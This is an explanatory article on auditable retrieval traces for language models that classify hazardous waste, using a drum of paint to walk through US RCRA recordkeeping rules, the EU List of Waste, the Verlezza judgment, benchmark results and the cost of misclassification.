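# Auditable retrieval traces for language models that make regulated classifications

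## What a retrieval trace is and why a classification may need one

A retrieval trace is a record of the queries an AI system ran to produce one answer, what those queries returned, and which part of the results reached the language model that wrote the answer. An expert, an inspector or a court can use it to check the answer. Such checks are most clearly needed in regulated classification, where someone puts a thing into a category and the choice has legal consequences. Examples include choosing waste codes and emission factors, which are the figures for greenhouse gas emitted per unit of an activity or material that companies use to calculate a carbon footprint. Companies have begun to let language models make both kinds of choice.

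### One drum of paint

Whether a full 55-gallon drum of leftover paint in a US workshop counts as hazardous waste depends mostly on the kind of paint. Oil-based paint commonly has a flash point (the temperature at which its vapor can ignite) below 60°C, which makes it ignitable hazardous waste once somebody discards it. Latex paint usually isn't in this category, because its flash point is higher or because it is mostly water. *Petition of American Coatings Association, Inc. and PaintCare Inc. to Include Paints* (2023), in which the two industry bodies ask the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for lighter rules on paint, sets out this distinction. *EPA Hazardous Waste Codes*, from Alabama's environment department (ADEM), lists the code for ignitable waste as D001.

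The right code depends on the drum's history as well as its contents, so the chemical names on the label can mislead. Toluene is a common paint solvent, and it also belongs to a group of solvents that the US list codes as F005 when spent. According to training slides from the North American Hazardous Materials Management Association (NAHMMA, 2025), a solvent in this group is F005 if the workshop used it for cleaning, but not if it is an ingredient in paint. The American Coatings Association and PaintCare, citing EPA letters, note that the solvent in paint is not F005 even if a worker added it pure to thin the paint.

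The list of waste in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 18 December 2014 amending Decision 2000/532/EC* (2014) has two codes for waste paint. Code 08 01 11* is for waste paint containing organic solvents or other hazardous substances, with the asterisk marking it as hazardous, and 08 01 12 is for other waste paint. Practitioners call such pairs mirror entries.

The hazardous-waste label brings storage limits and other duties. Under the rules in EPA's *Hazardous Waste Generator Regulatory Summary*, a business that produces 1,000 kg or more of hazardous waste a month may keep it on site for at most 90 days. One that produces between 100 and 1,000 kg gets 180 days, or 270 if the waste must travel more than 200 miles. Both must ship the drum under a manifest (a multiple-copy tracking document), meet the standards for putting waste on land, send it to a facility with hazardous-waste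 status, and keep records. The business pays for all of this. The label also affects the rest of the workshop's waste, because a full drum of paint weighs around 200 kg and a business escapes most of these duties only if it stays at or below 100 kg a month. The rules also depend on place and date. Seven states had already put paint under their own, lighter "universal waste" rules when the industry bodies filed their petition.

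### Invented codes, and what retrieval changes

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text. It answers a question by generating text that is likely to follow it, and a made-up six-digit code looks exactly like a real one. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Graph-Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework Enhances Decision-Making in the Circular Economy* that LLMs often invent industrial codes and emission factors. An LLM can also give a real code that is the wrong one. The two European paint codes, for example, differ by a single digit.

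Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. The system looks up material and has the LLM answer from it. In the standard version, software converts every passage in a collection into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors close together. It converts the question in the same way and gives the LLM the few passages whose vectors are nearest to the question's. When this search finds nothing useful, some systems let the LLM answer from its training. This is a fallback answer, and readers may not be able to tell from its wording that the search found nothing useful.

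Some systems search a knowledge graph instead of documents. A knowledge graph is a database of things (nodes) and the named relations between them (edges). For example, an edge called "has waste code" might join a node for solvent-based waste paint to a node for the code 08 01 11*. A graph query describes a pattern, such as "every waste with this code", and returns whatever matches it exactly. A crosswalk is a set of edges that links the codes of one classification system to those of another. Zhao and colleagues built a knowledge graph that connects 117,380 industrial and waste entities with classification codes and emission data. When a system searches a graph, it can produce a subgraph trace, which lists the nodes and edges it used. The trace can also record where each fact came from (edge provenance), which matters because an edge copied from an official list deserves more trust than one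 inferred by a machine.

None of this produces a trace by itself, so an operator who wants one has to build it. *ContextNest* (2026), a proposal for governing what AI agents read, points out that RAG in general has no mechanism for recording which version of which document informed an answer.

### Four records that people confuse

A company that claims its AI is "traceable" may mean any of four things.

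A system log records how the software ran. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical incident at a bank whose chatbot answers mortgage questions. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was serving customers, which prompt templates were active, and which settings controlled the length and variety of the answers. A log could record all of this and still omit the text that the model read before it answered.

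The model usually writes an answer's citations along with the rest of the text, but readers tend to treat them as a record of where the answer came from. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of which controls are feasible on AI systems while they run, distinguishes the documents the system retrieved, the content it passed to the model, and the citations the model produced. The retrieved documents and the content passed to the model make up the retrieval trace. The survey warns that nobody has independently verified the citations.

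The model's own explanation is the paragraph it generates to justify the code 08 01 12. A reviewer may find it useful as a list of claims to check, but the explanation can be sensible even if the model reached the code in some other way.

| Record | What writes it | What it can answer about the drum | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| System log | The surrounding software | Which model version and settings handled the request, and when | What the model read |
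| Citation | Usually the model | Which source the reader should open | Whether that source supports the code |
| Retrieval trace | The retrieval software | Which list entries the search found, and which reached the model | Whether the model relied on them |
| Model's explanation | The model | What reasons accompany the code | Whether those reasons produced it |

The second column matters most for an auditor. Ordinary software writes the log and the trace as events happen, so neither depends on an accurate self-description from the model. However, the trace shows only that an entry reached the model. Experimenters have to test separately for faithfulness, meaning whether the evidence shown actually produced the answer.

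Someone with access to an ordinary database can edit a trace after it is recorded. If the operator keeps the trace in a tamper-evident log, any later change can be detected. None of the four vendors in *Beyond Training*, including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Google, offered cryptographic proof of what their retrieval collections contained.

The trace also covers only part of what happens to a drum. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a longer chain that runs from source data through retrieval and inference to the decision, the action and its effects. A perfect trace does not rule out a human error at the loading dock.

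### What an auditor does with a trace

The basic use of a trace is to reconstruct a decision. Organizations can satisfy their formal compliance rules and still be unable to work out, after a failure, how their software reached a decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes this as a recurring pattern and lists three properties that evidence needs: reconstructability, evaluability and contemporaneity. Roughly, somebody must be able to rebuild the decision from the record and judge it, and the record must be made at the time of the decision, not during a later investigation. For the drum, that means keeping the description the worker typed in, the query, the entries it returned, the edition of the list, the model version and the final code. With all of these, an auditor can attempt a replay, running the same question again on the same data and model to see whether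 the answer is the same.

Next the auditor checks the sources. An answer can match its source perfectly and still be wrong, because the source was out of date, or off limits to that user, or credited to the wrong document. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models, includes seven checks for such faults that need no language model to run. They test whether:

- the system retrieved a complete set of evidence, and kept it in the text the model received
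- the documents were current on the date of the decision
- the search stayed within the user's access rights
- the citations exist and support the answer
- the numbers are right
- the system declined to answer exactly when the question had no answer.

Each check returns a score or an explicit "unknown". Besides the trace, the checks need a versioned snapshot of the document collection and a description of the case, including which evidence would have been sufficient. Sufficient evidence is easy to specify in a test but hard to specify for a live drum, because nobody has written it down in advance.

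If the code is wrong, the auditor wants to know which step failed. Suppose a drum of solvent-based paint left the workshop coded as 08 01 12. The search may have returned only the entries for paint sludge, or the right pair of entries from a superseded edition of the list, or both current entries, from which the model picked the wrong one. These faults produce the same wrong label but need different repairs. For this reason, *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026), an account of a working system for searching rules and standards, recommends keeping the full set of candidates behind every answer. Its results also give reason to suspect the search even when the question looks easy. A configuration that filtered documents by version and scope before ranking them scored 99.0 on simple lookups, 7.9 points ahead of the configuration it was compared with. On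 complex questions the gap was 10.3 points.

Traces may save the most work by making it possible to find other decisions with the same fault. Suppose a machine adds an edge to a graph from toluene straight to F005, without the condition that somebody must have used the toluene as a solvent. Every drum of toluene-based paint would then wrongly get that code. One trace would be enough to find the bad edge, and a search through the stored traces would list every other label that used it. Saved chat transcripts would not allow this, at least not quickly. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a test for research software that also fits waste classification. Under this test, a trace is useful only when common audit questions "can be answered mechanically". The paper's sample queries include listing every final claim that lacks support and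 tracing a number in a manuscript back to its source table.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

High accuracy alone does not show that a system can do without a trace, though a vendor might argue otherwise, because it depends on what the accuracy figure measures. The following calculation illustrates this with invented costs.

A hypothetical company labels 1,000 drums of waste paint, of which 165 are hazardous. (The proportion is borrowed from oil-based paint's share of the US architectural paint market in 2003, which the American Coatings Association and PaintCare put at about 16.5 percent.) Labeling a hazardous drum safe costs $50,000 on average in fires, cleanup and penalties, while labeling a safe drum hazardous costs $500 in unnecessary treatment.

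| Labeling method | Correct labels | Hazardous called safe | Safe called hazardous | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 970 | 25 | 5 | $1,252,500 |
| System B | 920 | 2 | 78 | $139,000 |
| Call every drum safe | 835 | 165 | 0 | $8,250,000 |
| Call every drum hazardous | 165 | 0 | 835 | $417,500 |

System A is 97 percent accurate and System B is only 92 percent accurate, yet System A's errors cost nine times as much as System B's. Calling every drum hazardous is right only 16.5 percent of the time, but it costs a third as much as System A.

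The same costs determine how sure somebody should be before calling a drum safe. If *p* is the probability that the drum is hazardous, calling it safe has an expected cost of *p* × $50,000, and calling it hazardous has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $500. The two are equal when *p* = 500 / 50,500, or about 1 percent. Above that, treating the drum as hazardous is cheaper. If a model is 95 percent sure the drum is safe, labeling it safe would still cost $2,500 on average, against $475 for labeling it hazardous.

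Different costs would change the threshold, and a real company could also test the paint. But as long as a missed hazard is far more expensive than a false alarm, a reviewer's time is best spent on the "not hazardous" labels. For these, a trace can show the reviewer whether the system had evidence that the paint was latex or merely found no evidence that it was not.

### How current models do on hazardous waste

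The closest published test is *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of environmental law enforcement. It has 2,521 items based on real Chinese enforcement cases, covering 14 tasks from screening a citizen's complaint to deciding on a penalty. About 41 percent of the items concern solid waste, and hazardous waste is one of five categories within that group.

If a task has a single right answer, the score depends on whether the response matches it. For open-ended tasks, another language model compares the response with a reference answer and a rubric, and the response passes only if it meets every core requirement. The overall score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to the stages before, during and after an inspection.

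OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest on hazardous waste, with 65.68 when its step-by-step "thinking" mode was switched off. It scored 63.5 in its default setting. The other four models in the overall top five, all Chinese, scored between 54.6 and 57.4.

The score of 65.68 is an average over 14 tasks, none of which directly asks for a waste code, so it doesn't measure how often a model would label a drum correctly. Scores also varied widely by task. Across all types of pollution, the top five models scored between 82.8 and 89.4 at identifying the type of penalty, where the facts are explicit and the rules well bounded, but between 22.5 and 29.1 at spotting contradictions in a file of evidence. In one hazardous-waste case about the sale of used oil, GPT-5.5 covered many of the facts but mostly listed them, while the far smaller Qwen3.6-27B connected the buyer, the truck, the barrels and the missing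 labels in a chain of proof.

In one task, the model receives a case with the relevant legal provision, then the same case with an altered provision, and must reach the right conclusion both times. The top five models scored between 69.9 and 77.6. Retrieval can at best give a model the correct rule, and these models had the rule but still went wrong in roughly a quarter of cases. The answer therefore still needs to be checked against the retrieved entry, even when the trace shows that the model received the right one.

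Yang and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, using prices from June 2026. They did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which may well do better. *WuYuEval* (August 2026) tested 33 models on solid waste management, but they are older still. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 94.64 percent on 4,590 multiple-choice questions, which means it got 246 wrong. The average across all models fell from 84.14 percent on easy questions to 42.50 percent on hard ones, but part of that drop is built in, because a question counted as hard only if two particular Qwen models had both failed it. Neither benchmark reports how often a model called hazardous waste safe, the error that accounts for most of the cost in the drum example.

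## The US rule that waste producers must record how they decided

Some US businesses already have to keep records of how they classified their waste. The requirement comes from EPA's *Hazardous waste determination and recordkeeping*, section 262.11 in title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations (40 CFR 262.11). EPA issued it under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main federal waste law. Most of its present wording dates from EPA's *Hazardous Waste Generator Improvements Rule* (2016), whose preamble explains the agency's choices and responds to comments on its 2015 proposal. The records EPA requires overlap with what a retrieval trace contains.

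Most states run their own hazardous-waste programs, which must be at least as strict as the federal program and may be stricter, according to EPA's *Hazardous Waste Generator Regulations Compendium Volume 12* (2022).

### Classifying the drum, step by step

Regulators call a business that produces waste a generator. The workshop with the drum of leftover paint is one, and it must classify the paint at the "point of generation", meaning when and where the paint first becomes waste, before anyone dilutes it or mixes it with something else. The workshop must reassess the paint whenever its properties may have changed, for example after exposure to the weather.

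The workshop first checks whether the law excludes the waste altogether. Household waste is one of the exclusions, so the process would end at this step if the same paint came from a homeowner's garage.

If no exclusion applies, the workshop compares the paint with EPA's lists of hazardous wastes. The entries often depend on where a waste came from, and EPA notes that generators can tell whether a listing applies only from knowledge of their process and materials. For example, a chemist can detect toluene in the drum, but no test will show whether somebody cleaned a spray gun with it, which determines whether code F005 applies.

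Next, the workshop must decide whether the paint has a hazardous characteristic: ignitability, corrosivity, reactivity or toxicity. Knowledge may be enough here too. If the manufacturer's safety data sheet gives a flash point of 30°C, the paint is ignitable. If the available knowledge is inadequate, the workshop must test a representative sample by a method that EPA has prescribed or approved as equivalent. The result of a prescribed test is conclusive if the laboratory performs the test properly. Any other test counts only as part of the workshop's knowledge.

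Until the results arrive, the workshop must handle the drum as hazardous. EPA took this position in a 1989 letter, and the EU's top court has since ruled similarly on waste whose hazards the holder cannot determine.

If the paint is hazardous, the workshop looks for further exclusions or restrictions that apply to that waste. A waste producer above the smallest size class must also identify every EPA code that applies, such as D001 for ignitable waste, and mark the codes on the drum before shipping it.

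The determination must be accurate. EPA added the word "accurate" in 2016, although some commenters called it superfluous. Others worried about generators who use the best information available but still get the answer wrong because of a supplier's mistake, and EPA made no exception for them. However, a generator that manages non-hazardous waste as hazardous still complies with the rule. It is therefore lawful to call every drum hazardous, which in the earlier example cost a third as much as System A's errors.

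### Knowledge that EPA accepts

Most generators classify their waste from knowledge rather than tests, so it matters what counts as acceptable knowledge. When a commenter complained that EPA had never described unacceptable knowledge, EPA replied that "guessing is not acceptable". A generator also may not rely on a resource that contains no information about the process or chemicals that produced the waste, or assume that waste is harmless until a regulator objects. Acceptable knowledge is relevant and verifiable, and the generator must organize it to show how it supports the conclusion.

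A fallback answer would probably fail this test, because nobody can verify the information behind it. Retrieving the right list entry isn't enough either, because the official list contains nothing about this workshop's paint. The system also needs facts about the drum, from sources such as the safety data sheet and the worker's account of how the shop used the solvent. The trace should show that the model received those facts.

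In a footnote, EPA advised generators to look for information that might refute their conclusion. The agency is more likely to accept a determination that weighs adverse evidence than one based on selected data. A full trace helps because it includes material the model retrieved but did not use. Suppose the search returned a safety data sheet with a low flash point and the model still classified the paint as non-hazardous. An inspector could see the conflict in the trace, but probably not in the model's citations.

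EPA declined to specify how much research is enough. A commenter suggested that a five-minute look at a safety data sheet could give an accurate result and still be too superficial. The agency replied that the sheet may be enough for some wastes, but others need laboratory analysis.

### What a trace can contribute to the required records

Paragraph (f) of the rule sets recordkeeping requirements for small and large quantity generators, which are businesses that produce more than 100 kg of hazardous waste a month. Their records must include what they knew about the waste and support their determination. EPA lists four types of record as a minimum, and a retrieval trace could supply some of them better than others.

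| Records that paragraph (f) requires | What a retrieval trace could supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests, sampling and waste analyses | Evidence that the system retrieved a laboratory report | The test itself, on a representative sample |
| Records of the methods, to show that the tests are valid and relevant | The text of the prescribed method | The sampler's and laboratory's own notes |
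| Records consulted about the process, composition and properties | The safety data sheet and purchase record, with their versions | Anything a worker knew but never wrote down |
| Records explaining the "knowledge basis" | The facts that reached the model | A statement of why those facts justify the label |

The third row fits best. A trace is in effect a list of the records consulted, whereas an employee might have to reconstruct that list from memory before an inspection.

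The first row is the worst fit. A representative sample is a physical portion of the paint that reflects the average properties of the whole drum. If pigment has settled at the bottom, a jar filled from the top may miss the metals in it. The trace can show that the model read a laboratory report, but not that the sample came from this drum or that anybody stirred the paint before taking it.

The fourth row is harder to judge because the model's explanation may not reflect its real reasons. The rule also requires a record of the basis for the generator's determination, and the generator is a business whose employees can be asked about it. It is safer for an employee who accepts the label to write down which retrieved facts justify it.

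The generator must keep these records for at least three years after it last sent the waste for treatment, storage or disposal. An unresolved enforcement action extends the period automatically. The generator may have to keep the records much longer than three years after making a determination, because EPA lets it rely on an old one as long as the waste and the process stay the same. If the workshop classifies its paint waste in 2026 and keeps shipping it until 2032, it must keep the 2026 records until 2035. By then the vendor may have withdrawn the model, which would make a replay impossible. The trace should therefore contain the retrieved text, since database links may no longer lead to the same entries.

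When a producer reuses a determination, one mistake can also affect years of drums. In EPA's 2013 data, the median large generator had six hazardous waste streams, and 46 percent had between one and five. A factory with so few streams might consult an LLM only a few times a year. Shops and laboratories have more reason to automate the work because they may discard many different products in a day.

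### The record that EPA decided not to require

In 2015 EPA proposed that small and large quantity generators should also keep records when they decide that a waste is *not* hazardous. Estimates put non-compliance with the determination rule at 20 to 30 percent. The agency hoped that generators would think harder about these decisions if they had to write down their reasons.

Many organizations objected to the proposal. Some argued that EPA had no authority over non-hazardous waste. Others saw no need for the records, since heavy penalties already gave generators a strong reason to classify correctly. Retailers and laboratories pointed to the number of waste streams they produce every day, and some commenters expected that generators would have to document everything they threw away just to be safe. Supporters replied that inspectors can hardly verify an unrecorded decision. They also thought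 the opponents had overstated the cost, because businesses already know what they buy, and warned that undocumented knowledge disappears when staff leave.

EPA mostly agreed with the supporters' arguments, but it left the requirement out of the final rule, as the opponents wanted. It rejected the claim about authority, citing two sections of RCRA. It agreed that penalties are an incentive, but pointed to the high rate of non-compliance as evidence that not all generators respond to them. On the burden for shops and laboratories, it said that it had known about the problem and had asked for solutions, and then said only that it was not finalizing the requirement. It found "some measure of validity" in many of the arguments on both sides and never named one decisive reason. EPA still recommends keeping these records as good practice, especially for waste that looks as if it could be hazardous,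 and inspectors can still order a generator to make a determination if they find no documentation.

Some states go further and read older wording about "other determinations" as covering decisions that a waste is not hazardous. EPA kept that wording partly so that these states could continue to read it that way.

In the earlier example, System A labeled 145 of the 1,000 drums hazardous and 855 safe. Paragraph (f) requires records for the 145, including the five false alarms. On EPA's reading, it requires none for the drums that the company determined to be safe, which include all 25 missed hazards, the more serious errors. Because of this federal gap, an auditor who reviewed only the mandatory records would find none of those 25.

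The size threshold makes this worse. Suppose a workshop's only hazardous waste in a month is the 200 kg drum of paint. If the workshop wrongly labels the drum non-hazardous, it will also conclude that it produces too little hazardous waste to have to keep any records.

Retrieval software weakens the objection about burden, because it can write a trace for every label without anyone filling in a form. A company that uses an LLM could document its "not hazardous" decisions at little extra cost. Federal waste law doesn't require it to, and a company that worries its traces could be used as evidence in court may prefer not to keep them.

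### The decision tool that EPA considered

EPA also asked in 2015 whether it or private companies should develop an electronic tool to help generators classify their waste. Many commenters doubted that this was feasible, because a reliable tool would have to account for industries, materials and chemical processes, and would be expensive to build and maintain. At least one commenter argued that the private sector would already have built one if there were a market. Others asked who would be liable if a generator relied on a wrong answer from the tool, and more than one thought 100 percent accuracy was impossible.

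The more favorable commenters wanted a narrower tool, and several suggested one for common or simple wastes. One proposed that it begin with filtering questions, including whether the waste varies from batch to batch and whether the user knows what is in it, and stop if the answers showed it could not help. Another asked for a record of how the tool reached its result, including the generator's answers to the key questions, so that inspectors could see the basis for the determination.

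That last request was close to a request for a retrieval trace, and it came years before companies began giving this work to language models. The filtering questions would also be useful for an LLM, which can otherwise produce a confident label for a drum with unknown contents. EPA did not adopt a tool. It promised only to keep exploring the idea, and said any such tool would be a guide and could not guarantee an accurate answer.

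The cost argument is weaker now because a general-purpose model can read a safety data sheet without anyone programming in each industrial process. The question about liability is still open.

### Who answers for a wrong label

EPA wrote in the preamble that the generator remains responsible for the waste determination even if it hires a contractor, waste broker or consultant, or relies on a supplier's information. The agency did not discuss software vendors, but nothing in its reasoning suggests that they would be different. A workshop might recover money from a vendor under their contract, but it would still have to answer to the regulator.

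EPA advised generators to ask their suppliers and waste companies why a material is or is not hazardous. A trace is one way for a company that buys a classification tool to find out.

A wrong label tends to lead to other violations. A workshop that believes its drum is harmless will probably ignore the limits on storage time. Generators may store hazardous waste without a permit only if they meet certain conditions, including those limits. A workshop that exceeds the limits loses this exemption, and regulators can charge it with violating the rules for storage facilities.

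RCRA counts each day of a violation separately. The maximum civil penalty is $93,058 a day if a court imposes it and $124,426 a day if EPA does so in a compliance order, according to eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables*. At the court rate, a 30-day violation could cost almost $2.8 million. These maximums date from January 2025 and still apply because a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the price data needed for the next adjustment, according to the White House budget office's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

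Actual sums can be far lower, even for large companies. In February 2024 Tesla settled a case that district attorneys from 25 California counties had brought under state law. Starting in 2018, investigators had secretly inspected the trash containers at Tesla's service centers and found batteries, antifreeze, waste solvents and waste paint. In the trash at the Fremont factory, they also found used paint-mixing cups and wipes contaminated with primer. Tesla agreed to pay $1.3 million in civil penalties and $200,000 toward the cost of the investigation, and to have an outside auditor check its trash every year for five years. Whoever threw away the paint cups had in effect classified them as non-hazardous, and a review of the company's hazardous-waste records might never have revealed this.

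RCRA makes it a crime to knowingly dispose of hazardous waste without a permit, send it to a site that has none, or make a false statement in a manifest or other compliance record. In a 1986 case against Hayes International, which refurbished aircraft in Alabama, a federal appeals court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the defendants knew the regulations classed their paint waste as hazardous. It was enough, on that point, that they knew the waste was a mixture of paint and solvents. Prosecutors also had to prove that the defendants knew the receiving site had no permit. On this reasoning, an LLM's wrong label would not necessarily protect a manager who knew what the waste contained.

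EPA and the states inspected 5,499 of 6,827 large quantity generators between 2020 and 2024 and found violations at 4,661, about 85 percent of those inspected, as Borst reported in *Watchdog* (2026) from the findings of EPA's inspector general. That count covers violations in general, so it doesn't show how many generators had misclassified their waste.

### Errors in the shipping records

Once a drum leaves the workshop as hazardous waste, its manifest goes into a national database called e-Manifest. The EPA Office of Inspector General examined this system in August 2026, and the results suggest that legally required records can be poor when they are not checked automatically. *Evaluation of the EPA's e-Manifest System* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.5 percent of manifests in each year from 2019 to 2024 were electronic. For the rest, waste handlers copied the details from paper by hand.

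Manifests from 2022 through 2024 contained about 356,000 different ID numbers for generators, and about 40 percent of these numbers were invalid. About half of the 1,300 ID numbers for treatment, storage and disposal facilities were also invalid. The 40 percent is not the share of manifests that were wrong, because a correct number counts once however many shipments it appears on, while each new typing error creates another distinct number.

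Some of the recorded quantities were impossible. The EPA Office of Inspector General found 800 manifests that each listed more than 1,000 tons, including four that listed nearly a million, although no shipping container can hold 1,000 tons. Many of the errors came from a misplaced decimal point or the wrong unit. The inspector general recommended that EPA set a maximum volume for each type of container and have the system check entries against it. EPA has set the limits and agreed to add the check.

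Under a rule EPA published in July 2024, handlers must correct a manifest error within 30 days of a regulator's request. By May 2025, EPA had not authorized any state to implement the rule, so only EPA could make these requests. Wallace reported in *Widespread errors found in EPA’s E-Manifest hazardous waste system* (2026) that the agency is considering ending paper manifests.

Electronic forms would prevent many copying errors but fewer classification errors. A computer can reject a drum listed at a million tons or an ID number that does not exist, but a wrong waste code is usually a valid code, so catching it requires information about the paint. The inspector general reported errors in ID numbers and volumes, which cannot be used to estimate how many codes are wrong. Anyone who uses old manifests to test an LLM's classifications would need to check the codes first. The test would also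 miss the most serious mistakes, because a workshop that wrongly classifies its paint as non-hazardous sends it away without a hazardous-waste manifest.

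## The EU judgment on waste that might be hazardous

Under EU law, a company must make a real attempt to find out whether its waste is hazardous, and must classify it as hazardous if it still cannot tell. The EU's highest court set this rule in 2019 in a criminal case from Italy. The rule matters for classification software because a language model is most likely to guess when information about the waste is missing.

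### How the List of Waste works

The EU's List of Waste assigns each kind of waste a six-digit code. The first two digits identify one of 20 chapters, the next two a sub-chapter and the last two an entry. In the codes for the drum of leftover paint, 08 stands for coatings, adhesives and inks, and 08 01 for paint and varnish. Every hazardous entry has an asterisk.

The European Commission's *Commission notice on technical guidance on the classification of waste* (2018) distinguishes three types of entry. Waste under an "absolute hazardous" or "absolute non-hazardous" entry takes that classification without further assessment. For mirror entries, such as the paint codes 08 01 11* and 08 01 12, the code depends on the composition of the particular waste.

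The decision that contains the list allows the hazardous paint code only if the organic solvents mentioned in that entry give the waste a hazardous property, such as flammability. This depends on how much of each solvent is in the drum, which a model can't find by searching the list. A model that only matched words could easily choose the wrong code by treating any trace of solvent as enough.

National governments may depart from the list for a particular waste if its properties justify this, and they must notify the Commission. Companies have no such power. A classification tool therefore needs the national version of the list as well as the EU one.

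### Two drums, five steps

The Commission's guidance divides classification into five steps. Suppose a European workshop has one drum of oil-based paint and one of latex paint. The workshop first checks that the contents are waste under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2008/98/EC* (2008), the EU's main waste law, and that no exclusion applies. It then looks for the right entry in the list. Both paints fall under the same mirror pair, so the workshop has to continue to the next step.

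In the third step, the workshop establishes what the paint contains. The guidance suggests four sources: information about the process that produced the waste, documents from the original manufacturer such as safety data sheets, national databases of waste analyses, and laboratory analysis of a sample. The workshop then looks up the official hazard codes for each substance, such as H330, which means "fatal if inhaled".

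The fourth step is to check whether the waste has any of 15 hazardous properties, such as being flammable, corrosive, carcinogenic or toxic to the environment. A laboratory can test directly for some of them, especially the physical ones. For most of the others, the workshop can check the concentration of each hazardous substance against a legal limit. If a test and a calculation give different results, the test result prevails.

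The drum of oil-based paint is easy to classify. Its safety data sheet gives a flash point of 30°C, well below the EU's 60°C threshold for flammable liquid waste, so the code is 08 01 11*. The workshop may still have to identify the paint's other hazardous properties for the label.

The latex drum takes more work because laboratories often report concentrations as a share of dry weight, whereas the legal limits apply to the waste with its water included. Suppose, with invented figures, that the limit for one ingredient is 3 percent and a laboratory reports 4 percent of dry weight. If the paint is 40 percent water, the ingredient makes up only 2.4 percent of the total and is below the limit. A tool that compared 4 with 3 would wrongly place the ingredient above the limit, and an auditor could spot the error only if the trace had kept the laboratory's unit along with its number.

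The last step is to check for certain persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down very slowly and have their own limits. If the latex paint passes this check too, its code is 08 01 12.

One hazardous property is enough for the hazardous code, but the workshop can use the non-hazardous code only after ruling out all 15 properties and the pollutants. A short trace can therefore be adequate for a "hazardous" label but should worry a reviewer if the label is "non-hazardous". The guidance warns that direct testing cannot rule out every hazardous property in a waste of unknown composition, because some of the properties have no direct test.

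Under the guidance, if the workshop has taken all reasonable steps and still cannot assess the paint, it "should consider" classifying the paint as hazardous. A year later, the Court made this an obligation.

### The Verlezza case

On March 28, 2019, the European Court of Justice ruled on three joined cases, C-487/17 to C-489/17, known by the name of one defendant, Alfonso Verlezza. The law report, *Criminal proceedings against Alfonso Verlezza* (2019), contains the judgment and the opinion of the Advocate General, a senior adviser whose view does not bind the judges.

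Italian prosecutors had accused about thirty defendants of illegal waste trafficking. The defendants included landfill managers and companies that produced, collected or analyzed waste. The waste was the residue left after plants mechanically and biologically treated municipal garbage. It can be hazardous because people throw batteries and printer cartridges into ordinary bins. Its mirror codes are 19 12 11* and 19 12 12. The prosecutors alleged that the defendants had relied on incomplete chemical analyses to choose the non-hazardous code and had put the waste in landfills for non-hazardous waste.

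Italian courts and legal scholars had disagreed for about ten years over how much testing such waste requires, as Goudie reports in *Waste* (2019). Some argued that the holder had to presume that waste with mirror codes was hazardous unless the holder could show that it contained no hazardous substance at all. They relied on the precautionary principle, which allows protective measures before science has settled whether a risk is real. Others relied on sustainable development to argue that the holder could choose to test only for substances that were very likely to be present given what went into the production process.

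The defendants argued that nobody could rebut a presumption of hazard, because no method identifies every component of a waste. They also relied on the wording of the EU rules, which in Italian call a hazardous code *opportuna* (roughly "appropriate") when the waste contains *pertinenti* (roughly "relevant") hazardous substances. Some readers took these words to allow discretion. The Advocate General compared the Spanish, Portuguese, French and English versions and found no such discretion. A model whose retrieval system holds the law in only one language could misread it in the same way.

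The Court rejected both theories. A holder must look for the hazardous substances that "may reasonably be found" in its waste, and has no discretion about this, but it does not have to prove that the waste contains none. It need not test the waste if the information it already has is enough to assess the hazard. Any samples it takes must be representative.

The Court then held that a holder must classify waste as hazardous if, after assessing the risks as fully as the circumstances allow, it still cannot in practice determine whether hazardous substances are present or assess the waste's hazardous properties. The Court added that the holder must not have caused this impossibility by its own conduct. It left the question of guilt to the Italian courts.

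### What the judgment requires of an LLM system

The judgment doesn't mention software, but a company that uses an LLM to classify its waste is still the holder and must meet the Court's standard. As under the US rule, the trace must show that the system retrieved data on the composition of the waste, not just the list entries.

The trace should also list each hazardous substance the system looked for and the result. Otherwise a reviewer cannot tell a drum without lead from one that nobody checked for lead. Even a complete safety data sheet may not be enough, because it describes the paint as sold. If workers also empty used brush cleaner into the drum, the solvents in the cleaner are substances that may reasonably be found there. The system has to ask whether workers do this, since no document will record it.

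A system does not meet the Court's standard if it guesses when retrieval fails, or if it automatically answers "hazardous" whenever a search comes back empty. The search may be empty because a server was down or an employee forgot to upload the data sheet. These are failures on the holder's side, so they don't make it impossible to determine what is in the drum. The sensible response is to treat the drum as hazardous for the time being and send the case to somebody who can get the missing information.

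| What the system has | What it should return | What the trace should contain |
|---|---|---|
| A data sheet with a flash point of 30°C | 08 01 11* | The data sheet, its version and the threshold applied |
| Full composition, with every property and pollutant ruled out | 08 01 12 | Each substance, its concentration and unit, and the limit |
| No data sheet, although the manufacturer could supply one | No final code; a person requests the sheet | The failed search and the request |
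| An unlabeled drum that analysis could not resolve | 08 01 11*, confirmed by a person | Every attempt to identify the contents, and why it failed |

A high confidence score from the model does not change any of this, because the Court set no probability above which a holder may call waste harmless. The test is whether the holder looked for the substances it could reasonably expect, and a model can produce a score of 95 percent without checking for any of them.

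### The cost of calling too much waste hazardous

One objection to a precautionary default is that it makes waste more expensive to handle and harder to recycle. Companies must track, package and label hazardous waste under special rules, may not mix it with other waste, and can send it only to facilities with a special permit. According to the Commission's guidance, classification affects whether recycling is feasible and economically viable. If all doubtful waste were classified as hazardous, recyclable material might end up in an incinerator or a hazardous-waste landfill.

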